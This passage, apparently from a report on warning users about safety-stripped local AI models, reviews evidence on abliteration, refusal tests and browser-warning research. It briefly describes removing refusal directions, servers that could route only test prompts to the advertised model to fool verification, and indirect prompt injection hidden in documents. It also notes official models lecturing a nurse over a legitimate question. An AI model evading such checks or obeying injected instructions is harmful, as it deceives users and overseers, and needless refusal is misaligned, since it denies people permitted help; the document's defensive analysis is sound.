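A server can also send requests to more than one model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes the replies from such a server as a mixture:

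Q = (1 − ε)P + εR

The ten-request test can miss a server that sends only some requests to a substitute model. If the advertised model refuses 80% of harmful requests, the substitute refuses 6.4%, and the substitute handles one request in five, the overall refusal rate is about 65% and the test would flag the server only 24% of the time. A dishonest service could also recognise well-known test prompts and send only those to the advertised model. Both papers are mainly about companies that save money by using a cheaper model, a motive that hardly applies to a runtime on the user's own computer. But a local program that balances requests between two models would have the same effect on the test.

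In all these cases, the identity verdict is "unknown" unless the application can find and check the file. If the user agrees to a test, the behaviour verdict describes how one server replied under one model name on one date, so the application should save the server, model name and date with the result. If there is no digest to reveal a later change, the behaviour verdict should return to "untested" after a set period. A week is arbitrary but workable.

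## What a warning can truthfully say

Most users won't know what "declared modified" or "rarely refuses" means, so the application has to put its verdicts into ordinary sentences. "This model has no safety training" would be a poor choice, because it is a claim about the model's history, which the application can seldom determine, and users will probably take it as a prediction of how the model behaves.

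### "This model has no safety training"

The sentence is true of some base models, but even those may refuse many requests. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three base models. A Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a Llama model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. The paper suggests that developers may now filter the text used in the first stage of training or add safety examples to it. If so, a base model may have had some safety training. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) tested this approach. Attacks succeeded 44% of the time against a standard base model and 11% of the time against one trained for safety from the start.

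A base model's refusals also depend on its instructions. In the LessWrong discussion *base llms refuse too*, one participant reports that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, the model refused all of them, though some of these refusals seemed to come from incompetence.

A few chat models also come close to fitting the sentence. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) states that its cybersecurity model had no dedicated safety alignment beyond basic instruction training. Yet the model did significantly better than Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HarmBench, which tests how models respond to harmful requests. A system prompt built into its chat template may have helped.

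For an abliterated model, the sentence is an overstatement, because the developer did train the model for safety and somebody later suppressed one result of that training. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for these two open-weight models, taught them to refuse, and taught them to put the system prompt's instructions above the user's. Removing the refusals wouldn't restore the missing biology, and it might leave the priority given to the system prompt intact.

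Other trained behaviors can change independently of refusal. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) made models more or less inclined to flatter and agree with the user, then gave them 296 clearly harmful requests. Refusal didn't consistently rise or fall with this tendency.

It is harder to say how much of the original refusal training survives in a stripped model. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) used a system prompt to make uncensored Dolphin models refuse, found the associated direction in their activations, and strengthened it in the weights. One model then refused every harmful test request without the prompt. The paper concludes that uncensored models keep a hidden safety direction. That may be right, but the direction could partly reflect a general ability to follow instructions, since a system prompt also made Pythia refuse.

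An application often cannot know whether a model has "no safety training". A model that carries out nine of ten harmful requests might be a base model, a stripped model or an official release with weak training. Even verifying that a model is an official release may not show how it was trained because, as *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) notes, the developers of official models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 don't publish their alignment procedures. An application should therefore write "no safety training" only when the developer says so, and attribute the claim to them. Otherwise, it can report the label or the test result.

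If a model is listed in the built-in catalogue of uncensored models, the application can report that researchers classed it as uncensored, but not that anyone removed its safety training. Lin and colleagues also include models that never had safeguards.

### Safeguards that don't come with the weights

A hosted chatbot has safeguards besides the model's own training. Partly for this reason, OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a "model card" rather than a "system card". OpenAI also warns that some developers will need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own services.

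| Safeguard | Where it operates | Present in an official model on a user's device? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Usually, but it varies in strength |
| Safety instructions in a system prompt | In the runtime or application | Only if someone adds them, and the user can often delete them |
| Filters for requests and replies | In a separate program | Only if the application includes them |
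| Account bans and monitoring | In the hosted service | No |

Abliteration affects only the first row. The other three may be missing from an untouched official model too.

If an application warns only about stripped models, users who see no warning may assume that an official model running locally has the same protections as an online chatbot. The application could correct this by adding one sentence to the description of every local model: "This model runs on your computer, without the filters or monitoring that an online service may add." It should omit the sentence if the runtime forwards requests to a remote model, and change it if the application has its own filter. The sentence shouldn't present the lack of monitoring as a fault, since privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model locally.

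A local filter can replace some of the missing safeguards. The cybersecurity model's publisher recommends Llama Guard, a model that screens requests and replies, and reports that adding it raised refusals of malicious requests to nearly 100%. That figure comes from the publisher's own test of one combination, but a filter does give the user an option other than deleting the model. It takes up memory, though, and a user who chose an uncensored model on purpose will probably turn it off.

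### What may happen to the user

The compliance tests in earlier sections are strong evidence that a stripped model will carry out more harmful requests, but they don't show that its answers will work. Young cites a study in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that among Llama 3 models without safeguards, dangerous capabilities grew with size. The models that fit on laptops are mostly the smaller ones. A warning can therefore say that a model "may carry out harmful requests", but saying that it "can teach anyone to make a weapon" requires evidence about that model's abilities.

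Claims about how stripped models treat someone who is suicidal are mostly conjecture, because the best tests used official models. *DistressBench* (2026) gave 25 leading models 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and scored the replies against criteria written by clinicians. The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, the median model 71.4%, and clinicians' own replies 98.7%. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it still missed at least one recommended step towards outside help.

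Refusal isn't necessarily good care for a user at risk of suicide, and it can do harm. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and Paeth, 2025), 43 therapists and trainees helped assess OLMo-2-32b, an open model. As users gave more signs of risk, the model became less likely to invite them to keep talking, which is contrary to clinical practice. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which few of the six models consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open.

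Removing refusals might therefore keep a model in the conversation longer, but it might also lead the model to supply instructions for self-harm. Even unaltered, gpt-oss-20b produced unsafe output in about 10% of OpenAI's harder test conversations on self-harm instructions. Crisis responses may be partly separate from ordinary refusals, but the evidence is too weak to offer reassurance about a thoroughly stripped model. When *Perturbation Probing* (2026) switched off 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B, the model mostly kept refusing in different words, and seven of its replies to suicide-related prompts became firmer.

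A warning can say "Don't rely on this model in an emergency", which is good advice for any local model, but no measurements support saying "This modified model will encourage suicide".

A warning that only stripped models are unsuitable for children would give parents too much confidence in other models. *CAREBench* (2026) found consequential child-safety gaps in every leading model it tested. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) compared six models under different system prompts and found that they varied substantially in how well they refused unsuitable questions from children.

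Stripped models are probably worse, because their makers try to remove refusals, including refusals of sexual or violent requests. WXXI News reports that several people on the social network X said they had used abliterated models to generate pornography. These anecdotes involve adults who asked for pornography, so they don't show how such a model responds to a child who asks about homework.

Telling the model it is talking to a child may help. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) tested questions from children aged 7 to 11. Hints that the speaker was a child improved scores by 8.6–46.8%, and stating the age improved them by a further 9.9–30.4%. The father who set up "homework-helper" could add his daughter's age to the tutor prompt. Whether this works as well on a stripped model is unknown, so the notice should still advise him to choose another model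 or sit with her.

**Accuracy.** Studies have measured the accuracy of stripped models. The results are mixed, but few users would notice the differences. Across 42 models that Young edited for the main comparison, the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) measured general knowledge in six models before and after suppressing their refusal direction, and the largest change was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6%.

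But a bad edit can seriously damage a model. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), one edit lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score on a school mathematics test by 18.8 points, while a version edited with a different program scored about 20 points higher than the damaged one. A variant edit that Young tried on Gemma-4-31B lowered its score on one coding test by 53 points. Neither the label "abliterated" nor a refusal test shows which kind of edit the user has.

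The tone of the answers can change even if their accuracy doesn't. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* found that two abliterated models used fewer words of uncertainty when they criticised their own forecasts. In the Qwen model, the rate fell from 3.5 to 1.3 per 100 words. This finding is weaker than the shift towards optimism because the word list was chosen after the experiment had run. The draft also describes an outdated chat template that garbled the system prompt of one abliterated model, so a user may blame the removal of refusals for a packaging fault.

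A warning that modification "makes the model inaccurate" would therefore often be wrong, and official models also make many errors. Without web access, the official gpt-oss-20b gave wrong answers to 91% of the short factual questions in OpenAI's SimpleQA test. Every local model should come with advice to check important facts.

Some applications give a model tools to open files, send messages or run programs. An attacker can then hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. This is called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average success rate of 19.6% using different attacks.

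Stripping a model might have little effect on how often it follows hidden instructions. *INFUSE* found that GPT-5 often treated such instructions as a legitimate part of the task. An instruction to forward a file may look ordinary, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests has no obvious reason to refuse it. A stripped model could still be more likely to obey a plainly malicious hidden instruction, but both possibilities are conjecture.

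There is slightly more evidence on harmful requests that come from the user. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five official models on matched requests with and without tools. Of the requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call under ordinary tool prompts. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models refused less when they had tools, and even less when asked to act. A good result in a chat test is therefore weak evidence of what a model will do with access to the user's email.

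Gupta and colleagues also suppressed a refusal direction and counted the unsafe calls again. In Command R 7B, the edit halved chat refusals, and unsafe calls rose from 12% to 18%. Unsafe calls hardly changed in Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-14B, they fell from 46% to 23.5%, but the edit also made the model refuse more harmful requests in chat, so this result doesn't represent a stripped release well.

The most useful advice a warning can give is to limit the tools the model can use. In *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, the rate of unsafe tool actions was 82.5% without a defence, 25.6% with a safety prompt and 5% with a fixed list of permitted tools. The list worked by blocking the most dangerous tool, even for legitimate work. Many home users could accept that, since a program that summarises documents doesn't need to send email.

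### Four warnings

Each of these warnings states what the application found and how, what may happen, and what the user can do. The model names are invented. The first is for a model with the verdict "declared modified, untested":

> This model's file name includes "abliterated", a word publishers use for models that rarely refuse requests. This app hasn't tested the model, which may carry out harmful requests that most chatbots decline. You can keep using it, test it or choose another model.

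The user can check the notice's first sentence by looking at the filename. The explanation describes what publishers mean by the word, so it remains accurate even if this edit failed. It also works for "uncensored", which may refer to a model that never learned to refuse. If the label belongs to a parent model, the notice should name the parent: "homework-helper comes from a model called alderlight-uncensored:8b."

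For an unknown, untested model, the notice has less to report:

> This app doesn't recognise this model. The file doesn't match any release on the app's list, and its labels don't indicate any change to its refusals. The app hasn't tested the model and can't tell whether it will refuse harmful requests or carry them out. You can test it or choose a model that the app recognises.

Many models with this verdict will be harmless conversions, so the wording must not suggest that something is wrong with them. "Unverified" would be shorter, but it sounds as though the model failed a check. If the application couldn't open the file, the second sentence would be false and should be replaced with "The app couldn't read the model's file."

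The third notice is for a verified release that rarely refuses:

> This file matches the developer's release of Fernmoor-7B-Instruct. In a test on this computer, the model carried out 9 of 10 harmful requests. It may carry out others that most chatbots decline. If other people use this computer, a model that refuses more often may be a better choice.

This wording doesn't assume that someone tampered with the model or guess why it complies. The count shows the user that the test was short. If the developer describes the file as a base model, the notice could add that the developer hadn't yet trained it to hold conversations, which would also explain any strange replies.

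A model whose label says "uncensored" but which still refuses needs the most careful wording, because the obvious summary is "safe":

> This model's name includes "uncensored", but the model refused 9 of 10 harmful requests in a test on this computer. It may still carry out harmful requests that are worded differently, and the app didn't test it with tools. You can keep using it. If you connect tools, it's safer to allow only the ones you need.

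Someone who wanted a model without refusals learns that this one may disappoint them, while anyone worried by the name can see that the result is better than the name suggested. The sentence about tools is included because the refusal test runs with tools disconnected, and refusals in chat do not reliably carry over to tool use.

Compare these with a vague warning, which an application could attach to all four:

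> Warning: This model may be unsafe. Use it with caution.

The warning "This model may be unsafe" is true, but it is also true of every other model on the computer. "Unsafe" could mean that the file contains a virus, that the answers are wrong or that the model swears. Neither a parent nor a security researcher could tell from it what the application found or what precautions to take.

An alarming warning makes definite claims instead:

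> DANGER! This model's safety training has been REMOVED. It will help anyone build a bomb. Never let a child near it.

The first claim is false for the verified release and a guess for the unknown model. For the two labelled models, it states the publisher's claim about the weights as fact. "Will help anyone build a bomb" conflicts with the test of the model that refused nine requests, and a model's willingness to answer doesn't show that it knows how to build one. The last sentence is sensible advice about unsupervised use, but when an official model carries no such notice, it implies that the official model is fine for children. The warning also offers no useful action, leaving the user to panic or ignore it, and the father who installed "homework-helper" still wouldn't know that the problem lies in the model he built it from.

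## Showing the warning so that users act on it

An accurate notice is useless if the user closes it unread. Most of the evidence about how people respond to on-screen warnings comes from web browsers, which warn about fraudulent websites, malicious software and insecure connections. A notice about a local model differs from these warnings because the user may have a good reason to keep a stripped model, while hardly anyone has one for typing a password into a fraudulent website.

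### Interrupting the user

For *You've Been Warned* (2008), Egelman, Cranor and Hong invited 60 people to a laboratory for what they described as a study of online shopping. The participants bought small items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards. The researchers then sent them phishing emails that imitated those companies and linked to fake login pages. The warning each participant saw depended on the browser they normally used.

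| Warning | Participants | Entered personal information on a fake page |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: covers the page and requires a choice | 20 | 0% |
| Internet Explorer, active: fills the window and requires a choice | 20 | 45% |
| Internet Explorer, passive: a pop-up box with no choices | 10 | 90% |
| None | 10 | 90% |

The passive warning did no better than no warning. It could take five seconds to appear, and any keystroke dismissed it, so two of the ten participants never saw it. The groups were small, and because the researchers didn't assign browsers at random, some of the gap between the two active warnings may come from differences between the users. But the passive warning's failure is a good reason not to rely on a small coloured icon beside a model's name.

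People in a laboratory may take risks they wouldn't take at home. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, avoided this problem by recording over 25 million real warnings in Chrome and Firefox from users who had agreed to share data. Users bypassed between 7.2% and 23.2% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, depending on the browser and the type of warning. For warnings about insecure connections, they bypassed 33.0% in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. People don't ignore every warning, and two warnings about the same danger can get very different responses.

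Few users look for further explanation. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of connection warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". A notice about a local model should therefore put its main finding, such as "carried out 9 of 10 harmful requests", in the visible text rather than behind a "Learn more" link.

### Obeying a warning without understanding it

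In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote and redesigned Chrome's warning about insecure connections. The new text was shorter and had no technical terms. The new design made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". They call this opinionated design, because the layout steers users toward one option. They showed different combinations of text and design to users of pre-release versions of Chrome and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the site.

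| Text | Design | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new design raised adherence by about 26 percentage points, while the new text alone made almost no difference. Adherence rose from 37% to 62% after Google released the grey version to everyone.

Most people still didn't understand the danger. In a separate survey, the researchers showed people the text of a warning and asked what might happen if they ignored it while checking email. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. With the new text, 49.2% chose correctly, compared with 37.7% with Chrome's old text. Felt and colleagues write that they failed to achieve their main goal, which was understanding.

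It is acceptable, though not ideal, for users to follow a browser warning without understanding it, because leaving a suspicious page is almost always harmless. This is a much worse result for a warning about a local model. If a bright "Choose another model" button persuades a counterterrorism researcher to give up a model she needs, it increases adherence but harms her. Users who switch models without knowing why may also install another stripped model later.

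A developer should therefore judge the notice by what users know after reading it. The developer could show it to a few dozen volunteers and ask them what the model might do that other chatbots wouldn't, and what they would change if a child used the computer. The answers would probably disappoint the developer, since five professionally written browser warnings did badly in the survey.

For most notices, "Keep using" and "Choose another model" should be equally prominent. Opinionated design, which makes one choice more prominent, makes sense where that choice is safer for nearly everyone, such as giving a model access to three folders instead of the whole disk. If the user closes the notice without reading it, the safer choice should also be the default. Two participants in the phishing study closed the warning without reading it and clicked the link again four or five times, but they were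 still protected and gave up, believing that the website was broken.

Making an option harder to reach has limited value. Chrome required two clicks to bypass a warning about malicious software or phishing and Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users bypassed more of these warnings. Felt and colleagues put the benefit of such obstacles at between 2% and 15%. They also worry that people who can't find the link to continue will switch browsers. Mozilla's *Designing Better Security Warnings* lists preventing this among the goals of Firefox's redesign. A user annoyed by one chat program can connect another to the same local model in minutes, and the new program may have no notice.

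### Keeping warnings rare

People stop reading warnings that they recognise. In the phishing study, half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's active warning said they had seen it before, compared with 20% of those who saw Firefox's. Internet Explorer used a similar page for expired security certificates, which are often harmless. Participants who recognised a warning were more likely to ignore it (r = 0.506) and less likely to read it to the end (r = −0.309). Egelman and colleagues also cite an experiment with Windows dialog boxes, in which people who had seen a warning several times dismissed it unread, then did the same with a slightly different warning in another situation.

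The browser records show a similar pattern. Chrome users bypassed 81.8% of the most common type of connection warning and 57.4% of a rarer one, and they decided faster about the common type. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, though they also suggest that the rarer error may surprise people more because it tends to appear on sites that used to work.

Warning fatigue isn't inevitable. Adherence to Chrome's redesigned warning was still 61% several months after its release. Most users saw it once a month or less, which probably helped.

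Akhawe and Felt advise designers to estimate how often a new warning will appear before they release it. The invented population of 1,000 models from earlier sections gives a rough estimate. Of its 50 stripped models, 40 have a label that suggests stripping. So do 2 ordinary models, by accident, and another 300 ordinary models match a known release. If the application interrupts users only for labelled models, it does so 42 times, 40 of them for stripped models. If it also interrupts them for every model it doesn't recognise, it adds 658 interruptions, of which only 10 concern a stripped model. People would get used to closing those 658 warnings and would close the other 42 too.

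For an unrecognised model, the application should add a line to the model's description, with a button for running the refusal test. It should interrupt the user only for a declared modification or a test result of "rarely refuses", and only once for each combination of weights and settings. Attention tends to recover when people haven't seen a warning for a while, and changing a warning's appearance slows the loss of attention with repetition, but neither helps much if the application shows the notice every morning.

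### Labels on AI systems

Research on AI warnings is newer, and much of it concerns labels that stay on the screen. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment with 2,800 recruited participants. They discussed a dispute from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat. The others saw a banner that identified the chatbot as an AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or gave this warning and described the harm that sycophancy can do. Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how right they had been in the dispute, and their intention to repair the relationship.

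The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to testing a permanent label such as "uncensored model" above a chat window, and the result is discouraging. A user could know that a model agrees too readily and still become more confident in a bad plan. However, the experiment didn't involve stripped models, and a notice about one can work more easily if it appears before the conversation, when the user can still choose a different model.

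*Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) reviews research on simpler labels, which tell people that they are dealing with an AI or reading its output. Some studies found that disclaimers made users more cautious and less reliant on the system, while others found that experienced users were often unaffected. Many people who run local models are experienced, so developers shouldn't rely on a label to change their behaviour. A less experienced user, such as someone whose relative set up the computer, may respond differently.

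*The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of AI disclaimers in finance and medicine, raises the possibility that some users read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more because of it. With a local model, the risk is that users credit the model with honesty when the warning came from the application. Naming the application as the source, as in "This app tested the model", would help, as would displaying the notice outside the chat so that it doesn't look like one of the model's replies.

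### When an unmarked model looks checked

Putting warnings on some items can make the unmarked ones seem slightly more accurate. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people 24 news headlines, 12 of them false. For some participants, six of the false headlines had a tag reading "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, these participants rated the tagged headlines slightly less accurate (0.187) and the untagged false headlines slightly more accurate (0.229) than a control group rated false headlines (0.220). When the researchers asked some participants what a missing tag meant, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

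The effect on accuracy ratings is tiny. A second experiment, which asked 1,568 people whether they would share headlines, found a larger effect. When no headlines were stamped, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When three-quarters of the false headlines were stamped "FALSE", participants would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

By analogy, a user who has seen a notice about one local model may assume that the application has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Pennycook and colleagues show that this inference is rational for anyone unsure whether items without a warning have been checked. Their reasoning also applies to software, although their numbers don't, because they studied headlines.

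How wrong the user would be depends on how many models the application has tested. Let s be the share of installed models that rarely refuse, c the share of models that the application has tested, t the share of tested models of this kind that get a notice, and f the share of other tested models that get one by mistake. If the application doesn't test one kind of model more often than the other, the chance that a model without a notice rarely refuses is

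s(1 − ct) / [s(1 − ct) + (1 − s)(1 − cf)]

Suppose s is 5% and the application uses the idealised refusal test from earlier, with t at 98% and f at 3.3%. If the application has tested every model, the chance that a model without a warning is stripped is about 0.1%, or 1 in 920. If it has tested only one model in five, because most users declined the test, the chance is 4.1%, or 1 in 24. A user who believes that the application tests every model would then underestimate the risk by a factor of nearly 40.

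In the second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues removed the effect by also stamping "TRUE" on most of the true headlines, so that participants could tell which ones nobody had checked. An application can't copy this directly, because no check shows that a model is safe. But it can give every model a status line, such as "Not tested" or "Refused 9 of 10 test requests, 3 October", so that users can tell which models have been checked. Some users will still read "9 of 10" as a pass. It is not known whether the status line works as well as the "TRUE" stamp, but a developer could test this cheaply.

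### Choosing the moment

An application could show a notice at several points, and it has more information at some of them than at others. The browser studies support interrupting people when they have a decision to make. The rest of this comparison is inferred from how local models work, not from experiments with them.

| Moment | What the application knows | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|
| Before a download | The name, the tags and perhaps a published digest | Someone still choosing a model |
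| First connection | The metadata, and the digest if it can read the file | Someone who didn't know what was installed |
| Throughout use | The latest verdict | Someone returning after several weeks |
| Before enabling tools | The verdict and the access requested | Anyone about to connect files or email |
| When another person uses the device | Only what accounts or profiles reveal | A child or other relative |

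The best time to dissuade a user is before they have spent an hour downloading a large model, but an application can warn them that early only if it handles the download itself. Many people download models with Ollama's own command, and then the application can detect the model only once it appears in the list of installed models.

Model registries could warn these users earlier, but the standard metadata has no field for refusal behavior, and most of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues identified lack Hugging Face's audience tag. The application therefore has to show its own warning.

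The most useful time to show the main notice is when the application first connects to the model, because this works however the model got onto the device. The application should read the metadata before the user types anything. The refusal test takes minutes, so the application can run it later, with the user's permission, and show a second notice if the result is "rarely refuses".

A lasting label is worth having because a user who dismissed the notice may want to look up its contents months later. But given how poorly the passive browser warning performed, an application shouldn't count on anyone noticing the label.

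Interrupting the user again is well justified just before they enable tools, because they are already making a decision, the harm is concrete, and the notice can recommend a specific limit. If they close this notice without choosing, the tools stay off. Closing the notice shown at first connection should instead leave the model available for chat, since otherwise the notice would block the user from using the model.

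The application usually can't detect that a different person is using a shared account. It can respond to a new operating-system account, or let whoever manages the computer create a profile for a child. It should show that person the notice when they create the profile, and let them choose a different model for the child. It shouldn't address the notice to the child, because "may carry out harmful requests that most chatbots decline" would make some twelve-year-olds want to try the model.

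The notice should appear at first connection, whether the user chose an uncensored model, didn't know about the model, or had it installed by another program. A user who chose the model needs only this one notice and an easy way to close it. A user who didn't know about the model needs the same notice, plus the label to return to later.

A stripped model relabelled as an official release is the case most like phishing, since the user has trusted a false identity. That justifies interrupting the user fully and recommending a choice, but only on strong evidence, such as a digest that matches a known stripped model, and not merely one that differs from the official release's.

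### Objections to checking and warning

Researchers, police trainers and novelists may have legitimate uses for a model that doesn't refuse, and some will find any notice patronising. Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled people bypass warnings more often. For example, Firefox users bypassed 34.8% of phishing warnings on Linux, compared with 8.9% on Windows. It would not be a failure if experts bypassed a notice about a local model, because an expert who reads one sentence, clicks "Keep using" and never sees the notice again has lost only a few seconds. The complaint that the notice is patronising would be much stronger if the application refused to load the model or asked again every week.

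Other users install stripped models because official ones refuse too many requests. A nurse who asks an official model about lethal doses and gets a lecture has a fair complaint, and telling her to choose another model is poor advice if that model will lecture her too. The application's refusal test already includes harmless requests. To address this complaint, a developer could add borderline requests like the nurse's and report how many the suggested replacement answered. An application that hasn't tested the replacement this way should suggest it less confidently.

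Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, objects to a few companies deciding what people may ask, and a notice could become a milder form of the same control. Opinionated design, which steers users toward the safer option, is a concern here because it works on people who haven't understood the choice. A notice respects the user's decision if it states a fact, presents the options evenly and lets the user's choice stand. The same rule should apply to official releases that rarely refuse, because otherwise the notice looks like a way to favor large developers rather than inform users.

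Privacy is the most serious objection. A list of installed models can reveal that someone writes erotica, studies extremism or distrusts online services. Any program on the computer can already read Ollama's list, but that doesn't justify sending it anywhere. An application can avoid most of the exposure by copying how browsers check for suspicious sites. In 2013, Chrome and Firefox downloaded a list of these sites and compared addresses with it on the user's device, contacting the list's provider only to confirm a match. A catalogue of model digests is small, so an application can download all of it and skip the confirmation. The server then learns that somebody uses the application, but not which models they have.

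Keeping detections private makes the notice harder to improve. Browser makers learned which warnings work by collecting millions of users' responses. An application that reported which models triggered its notices would be compiling the inventory that its users want to keep private, so its developer should test designs on volunteers instead. Other people may also see the screen, so on a shared or office computer the lasting label should sit in the model's details, where a passing colleague won't read it.

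False alarms can lead users to ignore later warnings. In the phishing study, people who didn't trust a warning were very likely to ignore it (the correlation between trusting and obeying was 0.76), and several explained that they had seen similar warnings that were wrong. Interrupting users only when the evidence is strong reduces this problem, and so does wording the warning so that it remains true even if the model turns out not to be safety-stripped. The application should also let the user mark a warning as mistaken, and it should save that answer on the device.

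These replies justify a notice that runs locally and that the user can permanently dismiss, but they would not justify uploading model lists or blocking models by default.

### Adding a filter or restricting tools

A notice works only if the user reads it and makes a sensible choice, and the sycophancy experiment suggests that even an informed user may remain exposed. A content filter or a limit on tools keeps working after the user has forgotten the notice.

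A local filter suits a household that wants to keep a particular model but doesn't want it to produce instructions for violence or self-harm. It will sometimes block the nurse's question too, which brings back the problem that led people to stripped models. It also does little about flattery or overconfidence, because each reply may look harmless on its own. The filter covers only conversations that pass through the application, so another program that connects directly to Ollama can use the same model without it.

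Limiting a model's tools guards against a different danger, that the model will act on the user's files or accounts. A fixed list of permitted tools worked better than a safety prompt in the network-management benchmark, and it inconveniences the user only when a task needs a tool that isn't on the list. An application should limit tools for every model, not only stripped ones, because official models also follow hidden instructions in documents. A false alarm then has no effect on which tools a model can use.

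Replacing the model is the most helpful option for a user who never wanted a stripped one. It restores refusals in every program that uses the replacement, and it needs no extra memory once the user deletes the old file. If an application's developer chose the stripped model, changing the default would protect the many users who never open the settings.

A researcher who chose the model needs only a single notice and a short list of permitted tools, but the father who built "homework-helper" needs more help. He should see the notice when he connects the model or creates his daughter's profile. Its most prominent button should offer to rebuild the tutor on a model that refuses more often, with his prompt already copied over. If he prefers to keep the original model, the application can offer a filter and leave the tools off.
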